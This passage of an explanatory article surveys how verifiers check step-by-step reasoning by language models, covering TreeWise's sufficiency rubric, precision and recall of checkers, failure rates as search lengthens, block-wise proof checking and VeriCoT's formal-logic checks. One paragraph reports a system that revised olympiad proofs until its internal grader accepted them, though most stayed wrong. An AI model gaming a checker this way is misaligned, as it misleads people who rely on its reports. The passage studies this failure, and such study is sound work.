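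Steps that people write have similar problems. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), which applies formal logic to human-written derivations, points out that a derivation can reach its target even when some steps don't follow from their cited premises. A failed check is also hard to interpret, because the writer may have reasoned badly or forgotten to cite a premise, or the translation into logic may be wrong.

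### Scoring a step

Weir and colleagues took their criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments that fall short of strict deduction. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed three criteria for a good argument in 1977:

- **Relevance:** the truth of the premise makes a difference to the truth of the conclusion. "Birds have wings" is clearly relevant to "birds can fly". "The Earth has oxygen" is barely relevant, although birds do need to breathe.
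- **Acceptability:** the premise is true, or the audience accepts it as true. The annotators scored this as factuality.
- **Sufficiency:** the premises together supply all the grounds needed to make the conclusion reasonable to believe.

Weir and colleagues added a test for redundancy, which checks whether each premise contributes anything that the others don't. Redundant premises are a particular problem in a search because the prover wastes time proving the same thing twice.

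Annotators score each premise from 1 to 5 on relevance, factuality and redundancy, where 5 is always the best score. They then score the whole step from 1 to 5 for sufficiency, using a list of more than 30 conditions. For example, a step with a premise that scores 2 or lower for factuality can get at most 3. If the premises omit something, the maximum is 4 if a ten-year-old would fill it in and 3 otherwise.

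A step counts as sufficient if it scores 4 or 5. These scored examples, from the instructions given to GPT-4, are for the claim that a suit of armor conducts electricity:

| Premises | Sufficiency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts electricity. | 5 | nothing is missing |
| Armor is made of iron; iron is a metal; metal conducts electricity. | 4 | armor isn't always iron |
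| An item conducts electricity if its material does; metal conducts electricity. | 3 | no premise states that armor is metal |
| Metal conducts electricity; a suit of armor conducts electricity. | 2 | the second premise repeats the claim |

A step passes or fails depending on whether it scores a 3 or a 4, and that choice still requires judgement. Many ten-year-olds know that armor is made of metal, so another annotator could reasonably have given the third example a 4.

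One of the annotated steps concerns a question about which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The right answer is erosion, and the step is:

```
Erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide.
├── Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider.
├── Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape.
└── The Grand Canyon is a landscape.
```

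All three premises scored 5 for factuality and redundancy. The first two also scored 5 for relevance, but the third scored 3 because removing it would hardly weaken the argument. The larger problem is that knowing erosion "can" change a landscape doesn't establish that it widened this one. NELLIE's proof about planting trees had the same gap. Deposition, one of the wrong options, can also change a landscape, so nearly the same premises would support it equally well. The step scored 2 because it lacked a causal link and included a premise of little relevance.

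The step therefore failed even though its conclusion is correct. The word "best" did not affect the score, because annotators had instructions to ignore it when a step doesn't mention the other options. So even a step that scores 5 may not show that one answer is better than another.

### What the annotators found

The resulting dataset, Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment (RDTE), has 267 steps for school science questions and 775 for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. ChatGPT and GPT-4 generated the steps. Some support right answers, some support intermediate claims used to prove a right answer, and some support the wrong answer that GPT-4 rated closest to correct.

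Only 27% of the steps were sufficient. About half (49%) had a premise of low relevance, and 36% had a redundant one. Among the steps scored for factuality, 28% had an untrue premise. Generating good steps was therefore hard even for the strongest model Weir and colleagues used, so TreeWise depended mostly on the checker to avoid bad proofs.

Two annotators scored each step, and they agreed 79% of the time on whether it was sufficient. Raw agreement can be high by chance when most labels are the same. Two people who each accepted 27% of steps at random would agree 61% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.53 for RDTE, compared with 0.34 for the Entailer data and 0.31 for the GPT-3 data.

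The rubric may not account for all of this improvement. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had worked through examples together while writing the conditions. Crowdworkers using the same rubric might agree less often. The authors also discussed every step where their scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off, and attributed most of these disagreements to human error, such as overlooking a condition.

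None of the steps for wrong science answers passed. We would expect this if the annotators judged well, since a sufficient step with true premises shouldn't lead to a false conclusion. For HotpotQA, some steps for wrong answers did pass, because the annotators didn't score factuality there. Few people know facts such as an actor's year of birth, so the annotators judged only whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true.

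### Choosing between a precise checker and a lenient one

Precision and recall also apply to single steps. A checker's precision is the share of the steps it accepts that people judged sufficient, and its recall is the share of sufficient steps that it accepts. Weir and colleagues combined the two in the F0.5 score, which treats precision as twice as important as recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

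TreeWise gave precision more weight than recall because accepting a bad step does more damage than rejecting a good one. A bad step can spread errors through the proof and waste search time on a useless branch. If the checker rejects a good step, the generator may have proposed another that works.

GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to check every step itself, since TreeWise makes hundreds of checks per question. Weir and colleagues therefore used distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. GPT-4 scored about 24,000 steps for each of the two subjects, and these scores became training data for a version of ChatGPT and for RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that NELLIE had also used as a filter. On the science steps, the results included:

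| Step checker | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE's RoBERTa filter | 33% | 76% | 37 |
| Entailer-11B | 45% | 68% | 48 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric and examples | 55% | 90% | 59 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's scores | 68% | 57% | 66 |

For GPT-4, the formula gives 1.25 × 0.55 × 0.90 / (0.1375 + 0.90) = 0.596. For the newly trained RoBERTa, it gives 1.25 × 0.68 × 0.57 / (0.17 + 0.57) = 0.655. The published scores differ slightly because of rounding.

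The ranking depends on the weighting. With equal weight on precision and recall, GPT-4 would win by 68 to 62.

Suppose a generator proposes 40 steps for a claim and 27% of them, about 11, are sufficient. At the rates in the table, GPT-4 would accept 10 of the sufficient steps and 8 insufficient ones. The new RoBERTa would accept 6 sufficient steps and 3 insufficient ones. A prover needs only one sufficient step that it can ground, so rejecting a few matters little when there are many.

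A strict checker does much more harm when good steps are scarce. Suppose a proof needs three steps and the generator has produced only one sufficient version of each. If the checker's mistakes were independent, RoBERTa would accept all three only 19% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4. The right balance between precision and recall depends on how many good candidates the generator produces.

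NELLIE's filter performed poorly on these steps, with only 33% precision. If 27% of the science steps were sufficient, a checker that accepted every step would have had 27% precision. The comparison is a little harsh, because the filter's training data followed the older, looser standard.

BaRDa is a dataset of steps taken from the earlier collections, on which annotators mostly agreed. NELLIE's filter and the newly trained RoBERTa both had an F0.5 of 72 on it. NELLIE's filter had 68% precision and 95% recall, while the new model had 83% precision and 47% recall. The new training made the checker better overall by RDTE's standard, but by the older standard it only traded recall for precision.

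The new RoBERTa also beat its teacher, GPT-4 with the rubric but no examples. Their recall was the same, but RoBERTa's precision was 68% and the teacher's was 59%. With only 267 science steps, that means RoBERTa accepted roughly nine fewer bad steps, which could be partly luck.

GPT-4 was more lenient than the annotators. In the table, a step counts as accepted by GPT-4 only if GPT-4 gave it a 5. With the cut-off at 4, as for the human scores, its recall rose to 100% but its precision fell to 49%. No checker reached an F0.5 of 70 on either set of questions. The best F0.5 on the HotpotQA steps was 56, from the RoBERTa model trained for that subject.

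### How TreeWise differs from NELLIE

TreeWise keeps NELLIE's backward search but prompts ChatGPT to generate the steps. This lets it handle new subjects without training a generator for each one. It can also search Wikipedia instead of a tidy collection of short facts.

For each claim, TreeWise retrieves 30 passages and checks whether any of them entails the claim. If none does, it asks ChatGPT for 30 statements that follow from the passages and might help prove the claim. It then uses other prompts to have ChatGPT decompose the claim into two or three premises, encouraging but not requiring it to use these statements. TreeWise uses no sentence templates, and normally generates 40 decompositions per claim, or 80 for the original hypothesis.

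With retrieval conditioning, NELLIE had to find support for only one premise of a step. TreeWise has to find support for every premise, even those taken from the retrieved text, which may reduce false proofs.

TreeWise also detects when a new claim paraphrases an earlier one, and reuses the earlier work. NELLIE often repeated the search when the same claim appeared in different words. NELLIE had a time limit, but TreeWise is limited to expanding 80 claims, so slow generation doesn't reduce how much TreeWise can search.

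### Accuracy and tree quality with the stricter checker

Weir and colleagues compared two versions of TreeWise that differed only in their step checkers. One used ChatGPT and RoBERTa models trained on GPT-4's scores, while the other used ordinary ChatGPT with a prompt and NELLIE's old RoBERTa filter. They measured accuracy and "tree integrity", which is the lowest score GPT-4 gave any step of the chosen proof using the rubric.

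| Questions and source of facts | Accuracy, old checker | Accuracy, new checker | Integrity, old checker | Integrity, new checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, WorldTree | 72.8% | 79.2% | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| EntailmentBank, Wikipedia | 69.0% | 73.2% | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1% | 51.3% | 62.9 | 66.6 |

The stricter checker improved both measures in all three tests. On the 340 EntailmentBank questions, it led to about 22 more right answers with WorldTree facts and 14 more with Wikipedia. On the 419 HotpotQA questions, it led to about 22 more. Chance could explain part of any one gain, but it probably doesn't explain all three.

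A checker can raise accuracy either by removing false proofs that would have outscored the right answer's proof, or by keeping the search from wasting its budget on bad branches, which lets it prove more right answers. The published results don't separate these effects because they omit the precision and recall of the finished proofs.

False proofs remained a problem in later results. In their work on microtheories, Weir and colleagues ran TreeWise with the retrained ChatGPT checker on science questions. With Wikipedia as its only source, it proved 84% of the right answers but chose the right option only 69.2% of the time, so a false proof must have outscored a true one on about 15% of the questions. When they added the facts GPT-4 had written, recall rose to 92% and accuracy to 78%, but false proofs still outscored true ones on about 14% of the questions. In 2022, this happened to NELLIE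 on only 8.3% of questions, although it proved far fewer right answers and used a much smaller corpus, which gave wrong options less text to match.

The integrity scores may give the retrained checkers' trees too much credit, because GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the trees. If the checkers learned GPT-4's mistakes, GPT-4 would accept those mistakes when grading. GPT-4's scores also matched the annotators' only moderately well. The correlation was 0.61 for science and 0.44 for HotpotQA, on a scale where 1 means that both rank the steps in the same order and 0 means no relation.

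The gains in accuracy on EntailmentBank are better evidence, because the right answers came from the exams. The retrained RoBERTa also did well when tested against human labels, which GPT-4 did not help produce. So the new checker was probably better, but a rise of three or four points in integrity is weak evidence that people would find the proofs sounder. The evidence is weakest for HotpotQA, where GPT-4 agreed least with people and wrote the incorrect answer options.

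### Other trained checkers

Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) had already used a trained checker to guide a proof search in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*. Their system, NLProofS, works forward from a set of facts towards a hypothesis and scores a proof partly by its weakest step. They trained its RoBERTa checker on valid steps from EntailmentBank and on bad ones made automatically, for example by deleting a premise or swapping it for an unrelated sentence. When they inspected 100 steps from each system, 77% were valid with the guided search, 65% without it, and 43% for an earlier system that wrote the whole proof at once. In the EntailmentBank test, where all the hypotheses were true, 33.3% of NLProofS's proofs fully matched the human-written ones, and ignoring the checker's scores lowered this only to 31.9%. On RuleTaker, a set of artificial puzzles that also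 includes false and unprovable hypotheses, ignoring the scores cut answer accuracy from 99.3% to 67.0%. This suggests that a checker matters most when the system also has to reject wrong claims.

No newer checker appears to have a published score on RDTE, so it is unclear how closely current models match the annotators. Some later systems also changed what they check. *Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2025), for example, used GPT-4o to split a claim into simpler parts and estimate how likely each part was, given retrieved evidence. Bonsai answered 87.7% of a sample of EntailmentBank questions correctly, compared with TreeWise's 79.2% on the test set. Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge that Bonsai cannot prove entailment systematically as TreeWise can, and say that a proof may sometimes be preferable to a probability.

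Bonsai's accuracy rose to 95.6% when GPT-4o read the scored parts and picked the answer itself. GPT-4o scored 96.0% on similar questions without a tree, so the tree may have contributed little to the choice.

An error early in a chain of reasoning can also mislead the checker when it judges later steps. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) proposes three requirements for a good checker: earlier errors shouldn't distort its judgement of the current step, later steps shouldn't affect that judgement, and it should have access to every relevant premise. None of the seven earlier methods in the paper's comparison met all three.

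In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a separate model to check each step as a language model answers a question from a set of passages. Each step must state one relation between two things, and the passages must support it. If a step fails, the checker explains why and the language model tries again. On HotpotQA and two similar datasets, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points over the best alternative. Having the language model check its own steps lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 75.2%, which supports the use of a separate checker.

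Kwon and colleagues first removed the 3% to 14% of questions in each validation set for which they found no fully supported line of reasoning. The reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the checker performs when the evidence is incomplete. They also used one model, gpt-oss-120b, to select the questions, help create the checker's training data and judge whether the final answers were right. This is a milder version of the problem with GPT-4 and TreeWise, because the judge compared each answer with a known correct one instead of grading the reasoning.

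## What happens when search runs longer against a fallible checker

TreeWise's retrained RoBERTa checker still accepted roughly one insufficient step in ten, and a longer search gives a checker more bad steps to judge. Suppose a checker accepts an invalid step with probability *f*. If a search proposes *N* invalid steps and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

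1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

NELLIE generates up to 120 candidates for each sentence it has to prove. If all 120 were invalid, a checker that wrongly accepts one in a thousand invalid candidates would accept at least one of them 11% of the time.

| Chance of accepting an invalid step (*f*) | 10 candidates | 120 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 11% | 63% |
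| 1% | 9.6% | 70% | nearly 100% |

To keep the chance of accepting any invalid step below 5% with 120 candidates, the checker could accept only about one in 2,300 invalid steps. Accepting an invalid step doesn't complete a false proof, because the step's premises still need support, but a false proof may need only one such step.

The formula can overstate how many wrong claims are affected, because real mistakes are not independent. Many of the 120 candidates are near-paraphrases that tend to get the same verdict, so they provide fewer than 120 separate chances for a mistake. Mistakes also cluster on particular claims. Suppose 10% of wrong claims have a plausible bad argument that passes 10% of the time, and bad arguments for the other claims never pass. The average *f* is still 1%, but the checker would accept a bad step for only about 10% of the wrong claims, instead of the 70% given by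 the formula.

Those claims are also harder to catch by checking again. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) used data in which eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers convinced at least six judges.

### Why the later finds are worse

For a single question, more attempts don't make an accepted answer less reliable. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts right attempts with probability *t*, then the share of accepted attempts that are right is

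*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Iyengar uses the term "precision ceiling" for the limit on how often a system can be right when it picks an accepted attempt at random. This limit doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

Precision falls as search runs longer when the questions vary in difficulty. The invented example below has 50 easy questions, where half of attempts are right, and 50 hard ones, where one attempt in a thousand is right. The checker accepts every right attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. The last column shows the score, with one point added for each right answer and four subtracted for each wrong one.

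| Attempts per question | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Share of answers that are right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.7 | 74 | 97% | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 29 |
| 120 | 53 | 34 | 13 | 61% | −83 |

Ten attempts are enough for nearly all the easy questions, and almost everything the search finds after that is a wrong answer to a hard question.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this with computer programs. They had models write 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks. They used the benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine whether accepted programs were correct. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1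 and Code Llama models, even if computing was free. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero.

Most tasks were either easy or very hard, as in the invented example. With more attempts, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in written mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before a checker accepted one, then had human experts recheck the accepted solutions.

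| Attempts needed | Wrong according to experts | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 13% |

Anyone who used the language model to audit the checker would have greatly underestimated the problem.

A long search is evidence that the question is hard, though it doesn't itself make a solution worse. Accepted solutions to hard questions are more often wrong, so a proof that took three minutes to find probably deserves less trust than one that took three seconds, even if both have the same score. The extreme case is a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, which should have no sound proof from true facts, so searching longer can only add false proofs.

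Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were wrong more often if a weaker model had written them. But across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that a stronger model's *wrong* programs were more likely to pass, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, so a checker's error rate on one generator's mistakes is a poor guide to its error rate on another's. The two findings can both be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

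### Why the highest score favours mistakes

NELLIE chooses the option whose proof scores highest. A score reflects both how good the proof is and how far the checker has misjudged it. As a search compares more proofs, the top one is more likely to rank first because the checker misjudged it. When a proof of a wrong option scores high, the checker has almost always misjudged it.

Suppose the right answer's proof scores 0.90, and each proof of a wrong option has an independent 1% chance of scoring higher. With 10 such proofs, at least one outscores the right answer's proof about 10% of the time, and with 100, about 63% of the time. A longer search may also find a higher-scoring proof of the right answer, so whether it helps depends on whether proofs of the right answer or proofs of wrong options reach the highest scores more often.

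In Iyengar's comparison, one method picked the answer with the highest score from Weaver, which combines many imperfect checkers. On MATH-500, this method was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by the judges' verdicts. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single judge's verdict.

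In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested a system that wrote database queries and revised them for up to 10 rounds, guided by a checker's scores. On one benchmark, they examined 37 questions that this system got wrong but a simpler system got right by ranking a few finished queries. In 15 of the 37, the first system had found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

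### When the checker also steers the search

NELLIE and TreeWise also use their checkers during the search to decide which branches to pursue. A mistake at this stage can cut off every route to the right answer, which lowers recall.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this loss on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the harder MATH. Their search generated several possible next steps for each partial solution and kept only those the checker scored highest. They compared this with generating the same number of solutions without guidance, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right solution.

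On GSM8K, guiding the search with a checker trained to judge individual steps raised coverage by over 20 points when the search produced one solution. By 16 solutions, the guided search had lower coverage than generating solutions without a checker, and at 32 it was about 5 points worse. On MATH, with a checker trained to predict whether a partial solution would succeed, unguided generation overtook the guided search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. In 77% to 89% of the failures with this kind of checker, the search had generated a promising partial solution at some step but discarded it because the checker ranked it too low.

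High coverage doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because the system still has to pick the right solution out of the 32. In Iyengar's analysis of unguided samples from Llama-3-8B on MATH, for example, coverage reached 98%, but a majority vote chose the right answer only about 43% of the time. The results of Yu and colleagues therefore show that guidance can discard right answers, but not that an unguided system would answer better.

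Chen and colleagues estimated how accurate a checker must be for tree search to do better than ranking finished candidates. They simulated checkers with chosen error rates on 700 database questions and 500 GSM8K problems. Tree search did worse than ranking when the checker's accuracy was 80% or lower, and did better only at about 90%. GPT-4 Turbo scored the right program above a wrong one in 94% of pairs on GSM8K, but only 76% on the database questions. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as ranking.

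Those models are old, but the condition still seems to hold. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that tree search works best when there is a reliable check on the finished answer, such as running a program's tests. NELLIE has no such check and judges a finished proof by the same scores that guided the search.

### Checking more than once

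One way to handle a longer search is to make the checker's threshold stricter. Iyengar tested this on software repairs, with a language model estimating whether each repair worked. When the system had only one attempt, rejecting repairs rated below 50% cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it threw away good repairs with nothing to replace them. The best plan used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. NELLIE's designers tuned its threshold for a particular time limit, so a longer limit would probably need a higher threshold.

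Another response is to repeat the check. If a step had to pass two independent checks, each with an *f* of 1%, the combined *f* would be 0.01%. With 120 invalid candidates, the chance that one passes would fall from 70% to 1.2%. As with NELLIE's paired filters, this lowers recall somewhat, and the gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes.

Extra checks often don't help. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random from the eight models. On MATH-500, the majority accepted slightly more right answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%), so the extra checks didn't help. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and with 64 candidates the system chose the right answer 4.8 points more often. A majority vote amplifies the most common verdict, so it helps only when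 most judges reject the typical wrong answer.

Adding more evidence of the same kind can help just as little. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines coding problems that contain a false premise, where a model writes the tests used to choose among 64 programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the system passed over a correct program on one benchmark, and helped by about three points at most on another. The paper attributes this to errors in the tests themselves, which adding more tests doesn't remove.

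The prover's and checker's mistakes overlap most when the same model does both jobs. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for research-level mathematics, found that this led to more false acceptances even when the two tasks ran separately. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on OpenAI's o3 made errors on 28.9% of o3's solutions, a higher rate than for any other model's solutions.

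The formula also assumes that the checker doesn't influence how candidates are generated. Some systems instead revise a proof in response to the checker's objections until it passes. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that did this on 30 olympiad-style problems. For 28 of them, it produced a proof that got full marks from its internal grader five times in a row, but most of the proofs were completely wrong. The revisions had removed the signs of error that the grader could detect, but not the underlying error.

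Dang and colleagues avoid this by extracting the claims a proof depends on and giving each one to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding argument. Other copies try to prove the claim's negation. If one succeeds, that counts against the original proof, however convincing it looks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system scored 87.6% on the same 30 problems, according to an automatic grader with reference solutions. NELLIE searches only for arguments in favour of a hypothesis, so it has no equivalent test.

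Narrower checks can also make a longer search worthwhile. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks each candidate answer against detailed sub-questions and the evidence for them. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions, the system's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. Having a model combine all the candidates instead stopped helping after 12 attempts.

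### Pseudo-Formalization: checking a proof in blocks

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues combine narrow checks with repeated ones. Their method rewrites a mathematical proof as a set of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical English. It works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the proof into blocks, without repairing it. Further calls compare the rewrite with the original.
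2. The model checks each block separately. It sees the block's premises and argument, plus the statements of any earlier results the block uses, and assumes those results are correct.
3. Another call reviews the reported errors, discards trivial objections, and matches the rest to places in the original proof.
4. The whole process runs *k* times. An error reported in any run counts, so a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

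One olympiad proof showed early on that a set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its opposite, −*d*. This was later taken to mean that all the nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} contains no opposites but has both signs. The error is easy to miss in a long proof. In the rewritten version, the earlier result appeared next to the step that relied on it, and the checker caught the error.

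The main test was Hard2Verify, which has 200 proofs that AI models wrote for competition problems, with a right-or-wrong label on each of 1,860 steps. In this work, a "positive" is a *detected error*, so precision and recall have almost the opposite roles from those they have for accepted proofs:

| Term | Meaning on Hard2Verify | Effect on which proofs are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | of the wrong steps, the share flagged | higher recall keeps out more false proofs |
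| Precision | of the flagged steps, the share that are wrong | higher precision rejects fewer sound proofs |

Additional runs can only add flags, so as *k* grows, recall rises or stays level, while precision tends to fall as false alarms accumulate. Barkallah and colleagues compared their block method with the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, judging every step with the whole proof in view. With eight runs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. If 30% of the baseline's flags were false, the block method's precision would be about 76%, compared with 70% for the baseline. The block method had the better balance of precision and recall for individual steps. For whole proofs, its recall was much higher, but its precision wasn't always better.

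The advantage doesn't come simply from making many small checks. When the researchers checked each original step in its own call, without the rewriting, they needed six runs (about 56 calls per proof) to match the baseline's recall from one call. Without the review in stage 3, the method did worse than the baseline, which suggests that many of the errors reported for individual blocks were false alarms.

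Repetition helped much less on harder material. A smaller test ran a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on 16 proofs of research problems in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single run of the block method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the baseline, at nearly the same precision. If each run's misses were independent, two runs would have found 88% and three 96%. But additional runs raised recall only to 71%, and the baseline barely improved. All the runs used the same rewritten version of each proof, which may be one reason they missed the same errors. With only 24 errors in the test, the block method's single-run lead amounts to about three errors.

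These tests measured how well the method finds errors in proofs that nobody had selected for passing it. A search that kept writing proofs until one passed would select for errors the method misses. If one flawed proof in 20 passed all eight runs, a search that tried 50 flawed proofs would on average find two or three that passed, whether or not the checker's mistakes were independent.

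## How VeriCoT and a 2026 hybrid prover check reasoning in formal logic

When a solver for formal logic reports that one formula follows from others, it is right unless it has a bug. This holds no matter how many formulas it has tested, so it avoids the weakness that makes long searches risky. But people and language models mostly reason in English, so a language model usually has to translate the reasoning into formal logic before a solver can check it. Researchers call this automatic translation autoformalization.

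Systems that check reasoning in formal logic usually translate it into first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects, their properties and the relations between them. "Every bird has feathers" becomes ∀x (Bird(x) → HasFeathers(x)), which means that for any x, if x is a bird, then x has feathers. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and ∧ means "and".

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer. Unlike NELLIE, VeriCoT checks reasoning that a model has already written. An argument passes only if every step follows from earlier steps or from premises that VeriCoT can find.

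### A benefits claim, step by step

The paper's main example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. According to a source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. VeriCoT handles each step of the model's reasoning as follows:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates the step into a formula. It reuses symbols from earlier steps where it can and defines new ones where it can't.
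2. A solver called Z3 checks whether the formula contradicts the statements established so far. If it does, the step fails.
3. If there is no contradiction, Z3 checks whether the formula follows from those statements. If it does, the step passes.
4. If it doesn't follow, Claude looks for supporting premises in the question, the source document or common sense, and translates them too. VeriCoT discards any premise that contradicts the established statements. If the step now follows, it passes, and its premises join the established statements.

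For Charlie, this gives (formulas simplified):

| Step in the reasoning | Formula | Premise added | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(Charlie, Bob) ∧ Parent(Bob, Charlie) | the same statement | question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. | common sense |
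| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | ∀x (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x)) | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. | document |
| Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(Charlie) | none needed | |

The third step gets the age limit wrong, but it is still true because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. The solver accepts the step because the weaker rule follows from the stronger one, though a checker that compared wording might reject it.

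Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. But the common-sense premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which is consistent with Charlie being at most 15. Without another premise that sets a lower limit above 15, the step would be unsupported rather than contradictory. The step would fail either way, but it is easy to make this kind of mistake about what a formula rules out.

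### Three ways to fail

VeriCoT gives a failed step one of three labels:

- **Ungrounded:** VeriCoT found no acceptable premises from which the step follows. This is the most common failure.
- **Contradiction:** the step conflicts with statements already established.
- **Untranslatable:** the logic that VeriCoT supports can't express the step, or the translation still had syntax errors after several attempts.

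The paper gives one example of each kind of failed argument, and all three arguments reached the right answer. The ungrounded one comes from ProofWriter, whose puzzles consist of short facts and rules about, for example, which animals visit each other. The model correctly applied the rule that if something eats the tiger, then the tiger visits the mouse. But it also claimed that the only eating in the puzzle is the mouse eating the tiger. The puzzle contradicts this, since the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT hadn't extracted that fact, so it reported a missing premise instead of a contradiction.

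The contradictory argument is about whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The model wrote that large therapeutic molecules can pass through them. VeriCoT had already taken a premise from the source text that the pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and had added as common sense that large therapeutic molecules weigh more than that.

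In the untranslatable argument, about tax law, the model remarked that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logic can't express possibility, so the argument failed, even though its conclusion didn't depend on the remark. Rejecting arguments over harmless asides and hedges like this lowers recall without making the accepted arguments any more reliable.

Most of VeriCoT's recall comes from its search for premises. Switching the search off cut the share of ProofWriter arguments that passed from 45.2% to 3.3%. The arguments that passed without it, about 13 of 400, all had correct answers.

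The search can also produce false proofs, because Claude looks for premises that would support whatever step it is given. One step in the tax argument is that a section of the statute covers all agricultural labor. VeriCoT accepted this step by adding, as common sense, the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labor. The premise only repeats the step, a fault that Entailer's proofs often had too.

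A language model can judge the added premises as a safeguard. It accepted 96% of the premises attributed to the source text on ProofWriter, but only 87% on BioASQ, which has biomedical questions with research abstracts as context. If a BioASQ argument needed four such premises and the errors were independent, all four would be acceptable only about 58% of the time.

The system in *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question before processing the reasoning, which prevents it from adding made-up context to justify a bad step. The paper's tests suggest that this separation helps with mathematics and longer arguments. However, the extracted premises may leave out some of the common sense that a sound argument uses.

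### What a pass is worth in each domain

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 400 questions from ProofWriter, 340 from BioASQ and 367 from SARA, a tax-law dataset. They report the first three rows below, and the last two are derived from those rows.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Arguments that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
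| Passing arguments with a right answer (precision) | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers whose argument passed (recall) | 56% | 26% | 17% |
| Wrong answers whose argument passed | 11% | 21% | 10% |

For ProofWriter, the share of right answers that passed is 0.452 × 0.941 / 0.758 = 0.56, and the share of wrong answers that passed is 0.452 × 0.059 / 0.242 = 0.11.

A pass on ProofWriter is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, because right answers were five times as likely to pass as wrong ones. Overall, 24% of answers were wrong, compared with 6% of those that passed and 39% of those that failed.

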